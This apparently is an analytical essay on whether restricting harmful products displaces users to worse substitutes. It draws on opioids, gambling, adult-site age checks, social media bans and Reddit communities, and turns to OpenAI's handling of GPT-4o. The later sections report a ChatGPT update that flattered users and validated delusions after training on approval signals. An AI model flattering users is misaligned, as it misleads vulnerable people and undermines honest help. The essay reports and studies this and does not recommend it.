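In 2010, Purdue Pharma replaced its painkiller OxyContin with a version that was hard to break, crush or dissolve. *OxyContin reformulation and drug-related-arrest rates, property-related crimes, child maltreatment* explains that people had been crushing the old pills to snort or inject them. The FDA approved the new pill, but this was still one company changing its own product, much as an AI company might change its chatbot's behaviour. The change made little difference to patients who swallowed the pills whole, but it made them much less useful to people who snorted or injected them, who could switch to heroin, a cheaper opioid.

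Heroin deaths rose in the following years, but that alone doesn't show the new pill caused it. States were also closing "pill mills", clinics that handed out opioids with little medical supervision, and some of their customers may have turned to heroin too as a result.

The economists Alpert, Powell and Pacula compared states to isolate the effect of the new pill. Purdue changed the pill everywhere at once, but people in some states had misused the old one much more than people in others. Suppose 1% of people had misused it in one state and 0.3% in another. A nationwide fall in the price of heroin should raise deaths in both. If the new pill was responsible, deaths should rise more in the first state, but only after the change.

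*Opioids and Chronic Pain*, a review of the clinical evidence, reports that heroin deaths increased most in the states where OxyContin misuse had been highest. The main weakness of comparing states this way is that the same states may have had more pill mills, so a crackdown on pill mills could produce the same pattern. Closing them affected all painkillers, so it would help to check whether heroin deaths followed earlier misuse of OxyContin in particular or of painkillers in general.

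Not all researchers blame the new pill for the shift to heroin. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* describes the findings on policy and heroin as mixed, and cites studies in which people had switched to heroin before 2010. Those studies show that the new pill didn't start the shift, but it could still have sped it up, and the comparison between states is good evidence that it did.

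*Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments* notes that overdoses involving prescription opioids fell after the new pill and tighter prescribing. But some people switched to heroin, an illegal drug of unknown strength. Total harm probably did not fall in the following years, and it may well have risen in the states with the most misuse.

This is the clearest known case of displacement to something worse. It happened even though only a small share of people prescribed opioids appear to go on to heroin. As in the worked example with five heavy users, a small group accounted for much of the harm and had a far more dangerous alternative.

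### Norway's slot machines

Norway banned slot machines in 2007. *Using the Synthetic Control Method* summarises research by Lund, which found that participation then fell for almost every kind of gambling except internet gambling. Most people evidently did not replace the machines with another game. Some seem to have gambled less in general, perhaps because the machines had kept them in the habit.

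*Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* likewise reports that participation in Norway fell most steeply between 2005 and 2007. It also fell in Sweden and Denmark, so the ban may not explain all of Norway's decline. But Sweden's decline was more gradual, and participation rose in Finland and Iceland.

People with the most serious gambling problems reacted differently. Bu and Skutle, cited in the same summary as Lund, found less slot machine use but more sports betting and internet gambling among gamblers who sought treatment in Norway. Total harm from gambling probably fell because so many people gambled less, but the benefit was smaller for this group.

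A temporary ban on gambling machines in South Dakota offers better evidence on harm. During the three months without them, the number of people seeking help and receiving treatment dropped quickly. It rose again when the machines returned, though not to its earlier level. A general decline in gambling would not produce that pattern.

South Australia tried a milder measure, removing 2,168 machines but leaving others in the same venues. In a survey of 400 people, only 7.5% had changed how they gambled. *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling* reports that gambling revenue rose. Gamblers could use the remaining machines, so there is little reason to think total harm fell.

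Before its full ban, Norway had also stopped slot machines from accepting banknotes, which made it slower to put money in but left the games available. Teenagers gambled less often afterwards and had fewer gambling problems. The share who gambled at least 80 times a year fell about three times as much as the share who gambled at least 20 times. So heavy users don't always escape a restriction, and a small inconvenience can affect them most if it comes up every time they play.

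### Self-exclusion from one company or from all of them

Many gambling companies let customers ban themselves for a chosen period, but someone who does this at one betting site can open an account at another. *Exploring the Users' Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder* describes how gamblers therefore had to exclude themselves from each company separately, which is hard to do during a relapse.

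In January 2019, Sweden introduced a national register called Spelpaus ("gambling break"). A person signs up once for one, three, six or twelve months, and nearly all gambling companies with a Swedish licence must refuse them. More than 41,000 people had joined by September 2019, according to *Who chooses to enroll in a new national gambling self-exclusion system?*. Britain's GAMSTOP works in a similar way for licensed online gambling.

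Sweden's self-exclusion register, Spelpaus, does not bind foreign gambling sites without a Swedish licence. *Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder*, a study of medical records from a Swedish treatment unit, found that patients who gambled despite self-excluding most often used these sites. These patients were more likely to have other psychiatric conditions than patients who stopped gambling completely.

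These patients are not typical of everyone on the Spelpaus register, because people it works well for have less need of a clinic. A broader sample is hard to find. In *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion*, Håkansson and Widinghoff (2020) surveyed 997 Swedes who gambled online, and only about 70 of them (7%) had ever excluded themselves.

A national register almost certainly reduces harm more than exclusion from a single company, because it removes hundreds of easy substitutes and leaves only unlicensed operators. It is less clear how much the register reduces total harm, because evidence that someone broke their exclusion doesn't show whether they lost more or less money than they would have without it.

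### What carries over to chatbots

OxyContin is the most alarming of these cases and the least like a chatbot. People who depend on opioids become physically ill without them, and heroin relieves the illness. Losing a chatbot can cause grief, and some heavy users relapse after trying to quit, but no comparable physical withdrawal forces them to find a replacement. A larger share of them should be able to stop rather than switch, which lowers the diversion ratio.

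However, people can switch chatbots with almost no effort. Moving from OxyContin to heroin meant finding a dealer and breaking the law. Even Norwegians who missed their slot machines in 2007 had to find another way to gamble at a time when few people carried a smartphone. So although a chatbot user needs a replacement less urgently than someone who depends on opioids, even a weak wish for one may be enough to make them switch.

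People attached to a particular character can't get it from another company, so they may try harder to get around a restriction than to find a new provider. Circumvention would then be a bigger problem than displacement.

Exempting general assistants from a law that restricted companion apps would, like the exemption for disposables, leave a close substitute available, since many people already use ChatGPT for companionship. If the assistant has better safeguards than the companion app, the exemption would keep people away from something worse, as Maryland's may have done. If its safeguards are weaker, the effect would be closer to that of the disposables exemption.

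Open-weight models resemble the unlicensed casinos because a national rule is hard to enforce on a copy on someone's own computer. The people most likely to use one may resemble the Swedish patients. Researchers have no figure for chatbots comparable to the 37% that experts gave for vaping relative to smoking, so the formula's value for a rival's harm is still a guess.

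## Restrictions on adult sites, social media and online communities

Online services are a closer match for chatbots than slot machines or cigarettes are, because someone who can't open one website can open another within seconds. There are also better records of their use. In one case, researchers followed the same devices before and after a block, so they could measure the diversion ratio instead of guessing it.

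### Age checks on American adult sites

Since January 2023, 25 US states have passed laws requiring adult sites to verify that visitors are at least 18, for example by checking a government ID. The laws apply across the market, but each site decided for itself whether to obey. Pornhub blocked all visitors, including adults, in nearly all of these states. Its competitors XVideos and XNXX carried on as before, relying on the difficulty of enforcing a state law against a Czech company. The result was close to unilateral restraint by Pornhub and some smaller sites.

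In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) measured the effect with browsing records from about 550,000 computers and phones. The records come from Comscore, which offers people rewards such as free software for letting it track their browsing. Because Comscore knows where each panel member lives, a visit by someone in Texas still counts as Texan even if they use a VPN to appear to be in Canada.

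The blocks began on different dates in different states, creating a natural experiment in which researchers can compare people who were affected with people who were not. But Utah, which lost Pornhub in May 2023, was no longer a suitable comparison when Texas lost it in March 2024. Brown and colleagues avoided this problem with a "stacked" difference-in-differences design. For each of the 15 states affected by November 2024, they took the 25 weeks around the block and compared the state's devices only with devices in states that had no block during those weeks. The effect is the change in viewing time in the blocked state minus the change in the comparison states. They then combined the 15 comparisons in one dataset and estimated an average effect.

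In the second month after a block, time on Pornhub was 54% lower than it would otherwise have been. Brown and colleagues then worked out what happened to the time people used to spend on the 25 largest adult sites.

| Time on the 25 largest sites | Minutes per device per week | Out of 100 hours | Share of the restricted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was already at sites that ignored the law | 2.29 | about 50 | – |
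| Continued at restricted sites, mostly by VPN | 1.41 | about 30 | 59% |
| Moved to sites that ignored the law | 0.49 | about 10 | 21% |
| Disappeared from these sites | 0.49 | about 10 | 21% |

Only the last three rows are relevant to displacement, because the law changed nothing for people who already used XVideos. Of the 50 restricted hours, about 60% continued through circumvention, 20% moved to a rival and 20% stopped. The diversion ratio, d, excludes the hours that continued. Half of the remaining hours went to rivals, so d is 0.5.

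A blocked site has no reformed version for users to stay with, so s is zero and the break-even formula becomes hB = 2hA − h0. If what people did instead of visiting either kind of site was harmless, the blocks reduced harm unless an hour at a noncompliant site was more than twice as harmful as an hour at Pornhub. XVideos and XNXX may well be more harmful, since they kept their unverified videos when Pornhub deleted its own in 2020, but a twofold difference would be large.

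Even if the rivals are no more harmful than Pornhub, the harm from the restricted hours falls by only a fifth, because most people got around the block. If the rivals are three times as harmful, that harm rises by a fifth.

### How far to trust the diversion ratio of one half

Some of the hours that "stopped" may have gone to adult material on social media, which Comscore doesn't classify as adult sites. Brown and colleagues estimate, though imprecisely, that time on TikTok and Reddit rose after the blocks. The estimated changes for TikTok, Reddit and Twitter add up to less than half of the time that disappeared from adult sites. If half of that time had gone to adult material on social media, d would be 0.75 and the break-even value would fall from 2 to about 1.3.

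Brown and colleagues also found no meaningful shift to fringe sites outside the top 25. This is encouraging for restraint, because the worst providers are on the fringe. But they followed each block for only about two months, and fringe sites gained visitors over the six months after Pornhub's 2020 deletion. The trend within those two months was encouraging, with total time on adult sites about 3% lower in the first month and 8% lower in the second.

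The panel has no minors, although the laws exist to protect them. Brown and colleagues looked for indirect evidence and found two conflicting results. People aged 18 to 24 gave up less of their viewing than people aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. If teenagers behave like this younger group, the laws work less well on them than on adults. But viewing fell more on desktop computers in households with children than in households without, and children probably used some of those computers.

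Comscore also can't record private browsing windows, where much of this viewing presumably takes place. Private windows don't hide a person's location, so they don't get around a block, but people who use them may respond to one differently from people who don't. Desktop computers made up 87% of the panel's devices, while Pornhub reports that 92% of its American visits come from mobile devices. The 60–20–20 split therefore measures the panel's behavior well, but the panel is unusual. The broad pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers, because Brown and colleagues found evasion and switching in every group they examined, and total viewing didn't fall by more than 15% in any of them.

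The most useful lesson for chatbots is that users kept three times as many hours on the restricted sites by using VPNs as they moved to rivals, the outcome critics of restraint usually warn about. Part of the reason is that a VPN restores the whole product. It wouldn't bring back a chatbot's old personality if the company had changed the model for everyone, so a change of tone should lead to less circumvention than a regional block or an age limit.

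### Why search data make displacement look larger

*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) studied the same laws using Google Trends, which shows how popular a search term is in each state. It compared states with a law to a weighted average of states without one. Three months after the laws took effect, searches had fallen by 51% for the largest compliant site and risen by 48.1% for the largest noncompliant site and 23.6% for VPNs. Lang and colleagues think total interest in adult content probably fell, but conclude that people adapt mainly by moving to sites that don't check ages.

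The 51% fall in searches for Pornhub and the 48.1% rise for XVideos, its main rival, start from different bases, so they don't show that nearly everyone who left Pornhub went to XVideos. In the Comscore panel, people spent 1.40 minutes a week on Pornhub before the blocks and 0.97 on XVideos. If searches were divided in the same proportion, XVideos's gain would replace about 65% of Pornhub's loss.

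Even 65% is probably too high, because Google estimates people's locations from their internet addresses. When a Texan searches for Pornhub through a VPN server in Canada, the search is missing from the Texas figures, so the person appears to have given up Pornhub. Brown and colleagues count the same person in their largest group, people who got around the block. This is probably the main reason Lang and colleagues ranked switching first and Brown and colleagues ranked circumvention first.

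Searches also measure attempts to find something, not how long people use it afterwards. Regular visitors may type a site's address from memory, while newcomers have to look it up, so search data probably overstates how much time people spend on a new rival site. It understates VPN use, because one search can lead to a subscription that someone uses every night for a year.

British figures may contain a similar error. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) cites a 30% to 50% fall in access to pornographic sites after the UK introduced age checks, and a surge in VPN subscriptions, in some cases of more than 1,000%. If researchers counted visits by location, part of the fall comes from people in the UK whose VPNs made them appear to be in other countries.

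### Experiments that take away a single app

Researchers can also remove an app from randomly chosen people, which makes it much easier to tell what caused any change. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day. Compared with a control group that kept Facebook, these users reported spending less time on other social media and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They still used Facebook less than the control group after the experiment ended.

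In the formula, d would be zero or slightly negative here. Facebook may lead people to other sites through links and notifications, much as a display behind the till led CVS customers to cigarettes.

Aridor (2025), in *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy*, blocked either Instagram or YouTube on participants' phones for one or two weeks and tracked the other apps they used. Participants moved some of the time to close rivals and some to quite different kinds of apps, and spent some of it off their phones. A regulator would therefore miss part of the substitution by looking only at rival social networks, but would overstate the rivals' gains by assuming that they received all the lost time.

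These experiments are the best evidence that people don't automatically replace one app with its nearest competitor. I still expect chatbots to have a higher diversion ratio than Facebook.

A social network is of little use to someone whose friends aren't on it, but a rival chatbot works equally well however many people use it. Allcott and colleagues also studied people who had agreed to give up Facebook for money, which probably excluded those most attached to it.

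### Australia's age limit for social media

Since 10 December 2025, ten platforms in Australia, including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube, have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from holding accounts. A company that doesn't faces a fine of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. The rule doesn't cover messaging apps or online games, and children can still watch public videos without an account.

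The regulator's own evaluation, eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the limit and again about three months after it.

| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used Pinterest | 16.6% | 21.8% |
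| Used BeReal, a photo-sharing app | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Used messaging apps at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Played online games every day | 26.4% | 29.0% |

Most children had no need to go anywhere else. Of those who still had an account, 50.2% said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said a platform's check had got their age wrong. Only 7.4% had used a VPN. But on American adult sites, VPNs probably accounted for most of the restricted time, because Pornhub's block actually kept people out.

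The increases in the lower half of the table look like displacement, and eSafety calls them early signs that children may be moving their activity elsewhere. But the survey had no comparison group, and the children were a few months older when surveyed again. Use of Reddit also rose, from 6.1% to 9.4%, even though the limit covers it. Either Reddit checked ages less strictly than other platforms, or some of these increases would have happened without the limit.

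Children did not report using AI chatbots more often than before. In Barnes and colleagues' survey of 12- to 16-year-olds, 23% to 40% of each age group said they had spent less time with AI companions since the limit began, and 8% to 12% said they had spent more. These ranges include those aged 16 and over, whom the limit doesn't affect, so the limit may not explain the changes. Still, neither survey supports the fear that barring children from social media drives them to chatbots.

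Parents also became less aware of their children's social media use, which may matter more. Among parents whose children had used social media in the past month, the share who didn't know rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. If children spend the same hours on the same platforms but tell their parents less, each hour may become more dangerous. Of the children who kept an account, 37.1% had one that listed them as 16 or older, which can remove protections meant for younger users.

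Earlier figures from the regulator were more favourable. The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026) gives a drop in account ownership from 49.7% to 31.3%. Barnes and colleagues mention a survey of parents that the regulator ran at about the same time. If the earlier figures also came from parents, some of the difference may be due to accounts that parents didn't know about.

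### Did the limit reduce use at all?

Barnes and colleagues tried to isolate the law's effect with a regression discontinuity design, comparing teenagers just under 16 with those just over 16. The two groups should be almost identical apart from the law, so a sudden jump in use at the sixteenth birthday would reveal its effect. The estimated difference in daily use was 5 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from −92 to +83 points because only 87 teenagers were close enough to the cut-off to count. That range is too wide to tell whether the law was useless or very effective.

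Their simpler figures are more informative. Between the two surveys, daily social media use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. If the younger group would otherwise have followed the older one, the limit reduced their daily use by 18 percentage points. That assumption is generous to the limit, and the older group had only 100 members. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using a restricted platform.

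*Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) found somewhat more compliance. In March and April 2026, 63.8% of the 14- and 15-year-olds surveyed had used a restricted platform in the past week, compared with 87.1% of those aged 16 to 18. If the younger group would otherwise have used the platforms at the same rate as the older one, about 27% of its would-be users were complying. The true figure could be lower, since social media use tends to rise with age.

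Bursztyn and colleagues also asked teenagers how many of their peers would have to stop before they would stop too. The average answer among those under the age limit was 68%, but they believed that only 30% had stopped. Teenagers also thought that those who complied were less popular. The researchers predicted that compliance would shrink, because most of those who had stopped would find too few others doing the same. The revised version of the paper, *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans*, reports that compliance fell from about 25% to about 5% within two months. Two of the researchers hold shares in a company that makes digital wellness tools, but the company had no part in the study.

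This mechanism should be weaker for chatbots. A teenager who leaves Instagram loses touch with friends who stay, and 42% of those still using the platforms gave their friends' presence as a reason. Talking to a chatbot doesn't require anyone else to be there. An age limit on companion apps therefore has a better chance of lasting than Australia's limit on social media, if companies check ages.

Too few Australian children left the restricted platforms for these surveys to provide a reliable diversion ratio. The surveys are better evidence about enforcement. The rule covers ten platforms but had less effect on teenagers' use than that coverage would suggest, mainly because the companies let so many teenagers stay.

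### Reddit's banned communities and Voat

Members of a banned online community lose a place with its own jokes, habits and regulars. Like people who lose an AI companion they were attached to, they have to rebuild what they had.

Reddit, a site made up of thousands of user-run forums, has banned many of them for harassment or hate. Some members moved to Voat, a copy of Reddit that was worse by almost any standard. It opened in 2014 with very little moderation and closed in 2020.

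Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, counted posts and comments in the matching Voat communities during the 90 days before and after each Reddit ban. When Reddit banned FatPeopleHate, a forum for mocking overweight people, in June 2015, the count rose from 180 to 46,750. When it banned GreatAwakening, a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory, in September 2018, the count rose from 3,727 to 36,051.

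These increases look enormous because Voat's communities started out so small. The Reddit figures in *The Big Ban Theory* (Cerulli, Cima and colleagues, 2026) allow a fairer comparison. In the three months before the ban, GreatAwakening's 4,550 regular members wrote 329,183 messages there. The extra 32,324 messages on Voat are about a tenth of that.

A tenth is a rough estimate of the diversion ratio, d. Some members went to sites other than Voat, which would make the true ratio higher, and some of the new messages came from people who had never used the Reddit forum, which would make it lower. But if d was 0.1 and the other members did something harmless instead, a message on Voat would have to be ten times as harmful as one on Reddit to cancel the benefit of the ban.

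Members of another banned forum also didn't make up for the ban by posting more elsewhere on Reddit. In the three months before Reddit banned ChapoTrapHouse, a left-wing forum, in June 2020, its regular members wrote about 866,000 messages there and 1.27 million in other Reddit forums. In the three months after the ban, they wrote 1.28 million in those other forums, an increase that replaced less than 1% of what they had written in ChapoTrapHouse. These are raw counts with no comparison group, and members may have regrouped on another site, but the counts don't fit the idea that people will post a fixed amount, wherever they can.

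### Fewer followers, but sometimes more extreme ones

The people who follow a banned community to a new site are unlikely to be typical members. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) studied The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and Incels, a forum for men who blame women for their lack of a sexual partner. Both moved from Reddit to their own websites. According to Ahmed's summary, participation declined after the move, but some of the content became more extreme, particularly on The_Donald.

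Whether total harm fell depends on the kind of harm. If each insult does a similar amount of damage, a much smaller forum does less damage even if its members are ruder. But if the main danger is that a few people will talk one another into violence, the number of messages matters much less, and, as in the heavy-user problem, a small, angry group that outsiders rarely see could be worse than a large one.

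Newcomers can also make a rival platform worse for its existing users. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues, 2025) examined six Voat communities about ordinary subjects such as gaming, technology and funny pictures. The number of active users peaked at 11,267 just after Reddit's FatPeopleHate ban, then settled at 2,000 to 3,000. But over the following years, the average toxicity of messages doubled, as scored by a language model trained to detect hate speech.

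The new arrivals changed the communities through their numbers, making up 60% to 80% of active users in most periods. Few became leading members. In most months, fewer than 5% of them were as well connected as the top tenth of existing users. Tomašević and colleagues couldn't match Voat accounts to Reddit accounts. Some of the new arrivals had probably found Voat on their own, and the site might have become more toxic even without any bans.

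Chatbot users have separate conversations, so someone who leaves ChatGPT for a rival won't directly make conversations worse for the rival's other users. But if the rival is a small company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings, and many new users join because they miss being flattered, their ratings could make the chatbot more flattering for everyone.

Reddit has also tried a milder measure called a quarantine, which leaves a forum open but puts a warning in front of it and makes it harder to find. In Cerulli and colleagues' data, regular members' activity after quarantine fell by 21% in The_Donald, 31% in ChapoTrapHouse and 65% in Braincels, another incel forum. These drops exaggerate the effect, because the dataset includes only people who had been active beforehand, and some of them would have lost interest anyway. Earlier research that Ahmed cites found that quarantines had little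 effect on existing members' behaviour but greatly reduced the number of new members.

Something similar may happen when a company makes its chatbot less clingy. People who are already attached may stay attached or look for a replacement, while others never become attached. The formula for total harm starts from the hours people already spend with a chatbot, so it leaves out this second group. A company that judged its restraint only by what happened to existing users would therefore underestimate the benefit.

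## What happened when OpenAI made ChatGPT less flattering

OpenAI judged its restraint largely by how existing users reacted, on whom it had detailed daily figures. In 2025 it withdrew a flattering update to ChatGPT, replaced its warmest model with a cooler one, and brought the warm model back within days. It retired that model for good in February 2026.

### The update that won its tests

In spring 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers built many versions of an April update, picked a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and A/B tested them on some users. Users preferred HH, a flattering version, and came back more often when they had it.

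The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the HH version felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised people extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April, and users complained at once. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

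According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT by scoring its answers on several reward signals, such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

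As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose an honest answer scores 7 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 4 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer wins by 6.6 to 5.0. If it counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 6.5 to 6.0, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though nobody has changed what either signal rewards.

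The A/B test was unlikely to catch the sycophancy because it also measured approval, through clicks, side-by-side choices and how much people used the model. OpenAI's release checks did not include a sycophancy test, though Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI later called the release a mistake and promised to let staff judgment block a launch even when A/B results looked good.

In this case, public pressure pushed OpenAI towards restraint, but only slightly. The restored version, GG, dated from late March, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. OpenAI went back no further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding. Like Juul's mint pods, GG was a close substitute for what the company had withdrawn, so the episode is weak evidence of how many users a larger change would drive away.

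### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

The larger change came on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 ChatGPT's default model. GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford and the charity Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. This suggests that an hour of using GPT-5 did less harm than an hour of using GPT-4o, but nobody measured the effects on users.

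OpenAI also removed the older models without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who said in a post with 10,000 upvotes that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Three days after GPT-5 launched, Altman said GPT-4o would return. Only paying customers got it back, so most users stayed with the more restrained model.

Users had reasons to protest besides the loss of flattery. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from the week after the launch. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some people objected mainly to losing the choice. About half of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15% of posts that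 said little or nothing about losing a choice.

A company that reduced flattery but gave people notice might face a milder reaction. Altman called the sudden removal of models that people relied on a mistake. He reversed it in response to complaints, and perhaps out of fear that users would leave, before OpenAI could have learned how many would leave for good.

In September, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT switch to another model partway through a conversation that turned to sensitive or emotional topics, even if a paying user had selected GPT-4o. Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that these switches became a separate grievance in the #keep4o movement.

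### "Code Orange"

In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told all staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the *New York Times*. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

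OpenAI had declared a different code orange that spring, to deal with sycophancy. The one over too little growth followed within about six months. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report both in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*.

Altman announced in mid-October that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Customers could choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". Adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations, which OpenAI had not allowed developers to offer since its break with Replika in 2021. The next two models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, came with controls for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI (2026) attributes these changes to feedback from GPT-4o users.

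Competition intensified in the following weeks. Google's Gemini had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’*. A new Gemini model then overtook OpenAI's on a prominent public ranking. In early December, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals".

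User signals include the kind of feedback that had helped produce HH. Schechner and colleagues report that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on millions of users' choices between pairs of answers, and that daily use jumped as a result. One person who worked on the model called it a "wow" bump. So Altman had evidence that this kind of training increased engagement.

OpenAI said it now balanced user feedback with expert review and safety systems, so that ChatGPT could become warmer without becoming too agreeable. In October it also reported a 65% cut in the share of replies that broke its mental health guidelines. Making the tone friendlier while tightening crisis safeguards is possible in principle, since the political experiments described earlier found that people mainly enjoyed the validation, while one-sided facts did most to harden their views.

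A product can become warmer without becoming more sycophantic, and no study has measured whether these changes brought back the old flattery. GPT-5.2 was slightly more popular than GPT-4o in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, which suggests that OpenAI could make a newer model appeal to ordinary users without copying the old one.

### The adult mode that never launched

OpenAI twice delayed its plan for erotic conversations, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors (The Next Web, *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*, 2026). The company's advisory board on wellbeing had unanimously opposed the plan.

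Age checks were another obstacle. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI's system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. At that rate, some 12 million of the 100 million weekly users under 18 would have gained access. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* reported that the feature still had no launch date and the existing limits remained in place.

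Rivals already offered sexual content, so OpenAI was giving up a market it could have entered. Competition may explain why OpenAI announced the feature, but it didn't force the company to go ahead. The people who stopped the feature included investors, who would ordinarily want more users, and some evidently thought it would cost the company more than it brought in.

### How many people still used GPT-4o

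OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later. Altman had promised the previous October to keep it for paying adults, at least for the time being. OpenAI attributed the decision to low demand, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. But *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved too much*, a *Wall Street Journal* article that To Vima republished, reports that officials also said in internal meetings that they had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer alternatives.

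The number of people in that 0.1% is uncertain. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates about 100,000, assuming 100 million daily users. The earlier figure of 900,000 assumes OpenAI meant 0.1% of weekly users.

The 0.1% figure is also a poor measure of how many people had wanted the old model. By January, users had to pay at least $20 a month and select GPT-4o from a submenu for every new chat. If one ChatGPT user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. The figure excludes anyone who had left for another company after August.

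GPT-4o's last users were not the only ones with a strong attachment. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. Many of those 1.2 million must have been talking to newer models.

### Where GPT-4o's users went

No published data track individual GPT-4o users before and after the model's retirement. The available figures cover whole companies and are a poor guide to what those users did. AI Scroll's *GPT-4o Retires* presents the retirement alongside a fall in ChatGPT's share of the American market for AI apps, which Apptopia measured as dropping from 69.1% to 45.3%. But Fortune (2026) published Apptopia's findings on 5 February, eight days before OpenAI retired GPT-4o, and reported that ChatGPT had lost share to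 Gemini.

Even accurate market share figures from later months would not show the departures. If GPT-4o's daily users made up 0.1% of ChatGPT's users and all of them had left, a market share of 45.3% would have fallen by about 0.05 percentage points, which is less than ordinary weekly variation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that OpenAI was struggling with subscribers who cancelled, who could include GPT-4o's users, but does not give the number who left because of the model.

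Some people said they intended to switch, which is better evidence. PC Gamer quotes the owner of an account called Code and Chaos AI, who had moved an AI partner, Rowan, to Claude months before OpenAI retired GPT-4o for the final time. OpenAI had already restored the model by the time of the move, but the owner no longer wanted to wait for it to be removed again. Restoring GPT-4o in August therefore didn't win back everyone who was upset by its removal.

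The move had drawbacks. Claude's subscription was $17 a month, its best model used up the allowance quickly, and Rowan's voice needed a separate service. Anthropic had promised to keep that model only until 24 November 2026, so Rowan might soon have to move again. PC Gamer also found that most of the accounts discussing such moves linked to Patreon pages, books or other things for sale. Their owners had a reason to make switching look popular, and we can't tell from their posts how many followers switched.

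Companies advertised to people who had lost GPT-4o. *Best ChatGPT 4o Alternative*, a page on the companion app Nastia's website, is subtitled "Where 800K Users Are Going After the Shutdown" and offers "uncensored AI chat". The 800,000 is Nastia's figure for how many people had lost GPT-4o, and the company gives no evidence of how many joined its app. The page does show that a less restricted provider saw OpenAI's decision as a chance to recruit users, as critics of restraint would expect.

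### The route through the API

Other users tried to keep using GPT-4o. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes people setting up their own versions through the API. This probably also bypassed some protections, since the automatic switch to another model in emotional conversations was a feature of ChatGPT.

VentureBeat reported that OpenAI would also withdraw chatgpt-4o-latest, the version closest to the one in ChatGPT, from the API in mid-February. According to Wu, the newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024, before the spring 2025 updates. Users attached to GPT-4o's later personality could therefore get only an earlier version of the model through the API.

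The remaining route is due to close on 14 January 2027, when OpenAI plans to shut down the last general GPT-4o versions, according to its schedule for developers, updated in autumn 2026. Anyone still using them for companionship will then face the same decision again.

### What the #keep4o posts reveal about leaving

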